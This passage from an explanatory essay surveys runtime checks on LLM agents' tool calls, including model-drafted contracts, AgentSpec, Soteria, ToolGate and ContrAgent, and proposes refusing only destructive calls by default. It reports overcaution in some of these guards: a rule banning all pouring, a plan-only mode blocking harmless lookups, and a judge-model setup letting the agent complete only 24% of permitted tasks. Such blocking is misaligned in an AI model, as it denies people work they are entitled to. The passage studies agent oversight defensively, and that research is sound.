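- *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) compared contracts for 110 programs with experts' versions. Only four had a fault of this kind. Three preconditions were too weak and one postcondition was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail.
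- In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), Claude 4.5's postconditions scored 0.81 for correctness but 0.28 for completeness, even after improvements to the method.

The second result comes from favourable conditions, in which tests and a program verifier could expose bad drafts. Few operators have tests for what a cloud provider's deletion command must not do. The third result is the most relevant to the objection. A drafted contract may well be true and still leave out most of what matters, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a false clause than a missing one. That study covers only postconditions, but there is no obvious reason why preconditions about a remote system would be easier to state completely.

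Model-written rules for agents have been both too narrow and too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87% of the risky programs. One rule meant to protect configuration files recognized only the files named in its examples. Another, meant to prevent harmful pouring, banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. For the household tasks, the paper gives 95.56% in one place as the share of risky cases stopped and in another as the rules' precision, the share of stopped cases that were really risky. Precision fits better with the reported recall of 71%, which implies that the rules missed about three in ten dangerous tasks. When reviewing Soteria's results after a first round of checking, He and colleagues also found rules that were missing or wrongly encoded.

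### Refusing when a fact is unknown

The checking program can also refuse any call for which it lacks a fact it needs. ToolGate does this when a required entry is missing from its list. AgentSpec's hand-written pouring rule similarly lists the objects that may get wet and forbids the robot to pour onto anything else. For `delete_volume`, an unreachable backup log would block the deletion. This is worthwhile because the worst likely outcome is that the company pays for a test disk a little longer.

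This protects only against missing facts that the contract requires. The contract for `prune` has no clause about the order of the list, so the program has all the facts it needs and allows the call. A stricter default would refuse every call that nobody has approved in advance. Soteria has a mode that permits only the calls in the verified plan. In an example from He and colleagues' paper, a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, and this mode blocks the lookup even though it is harmless. The paper reports no results for this mode.

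Xiao and colleagues' experiment suggests how much excessive caution can limit an agent's permitted work. One comparison system used a second model to judge every call. It matched ContrAgent on forbidden tasks, at 98%, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones, few enough that an operator would soon turn the system off.

It therefore makes sense to refuse by default only calls that destroy something or can't be undone, and to let lookups through. ToolContractGate's shadow mode, which records the calls it would have blocked but allows all of them, could help an operator decide which calls to refuse. After a few weeks of ordinary work, the operator could count how many of the recorded calls were harmless before letting the program block anything.
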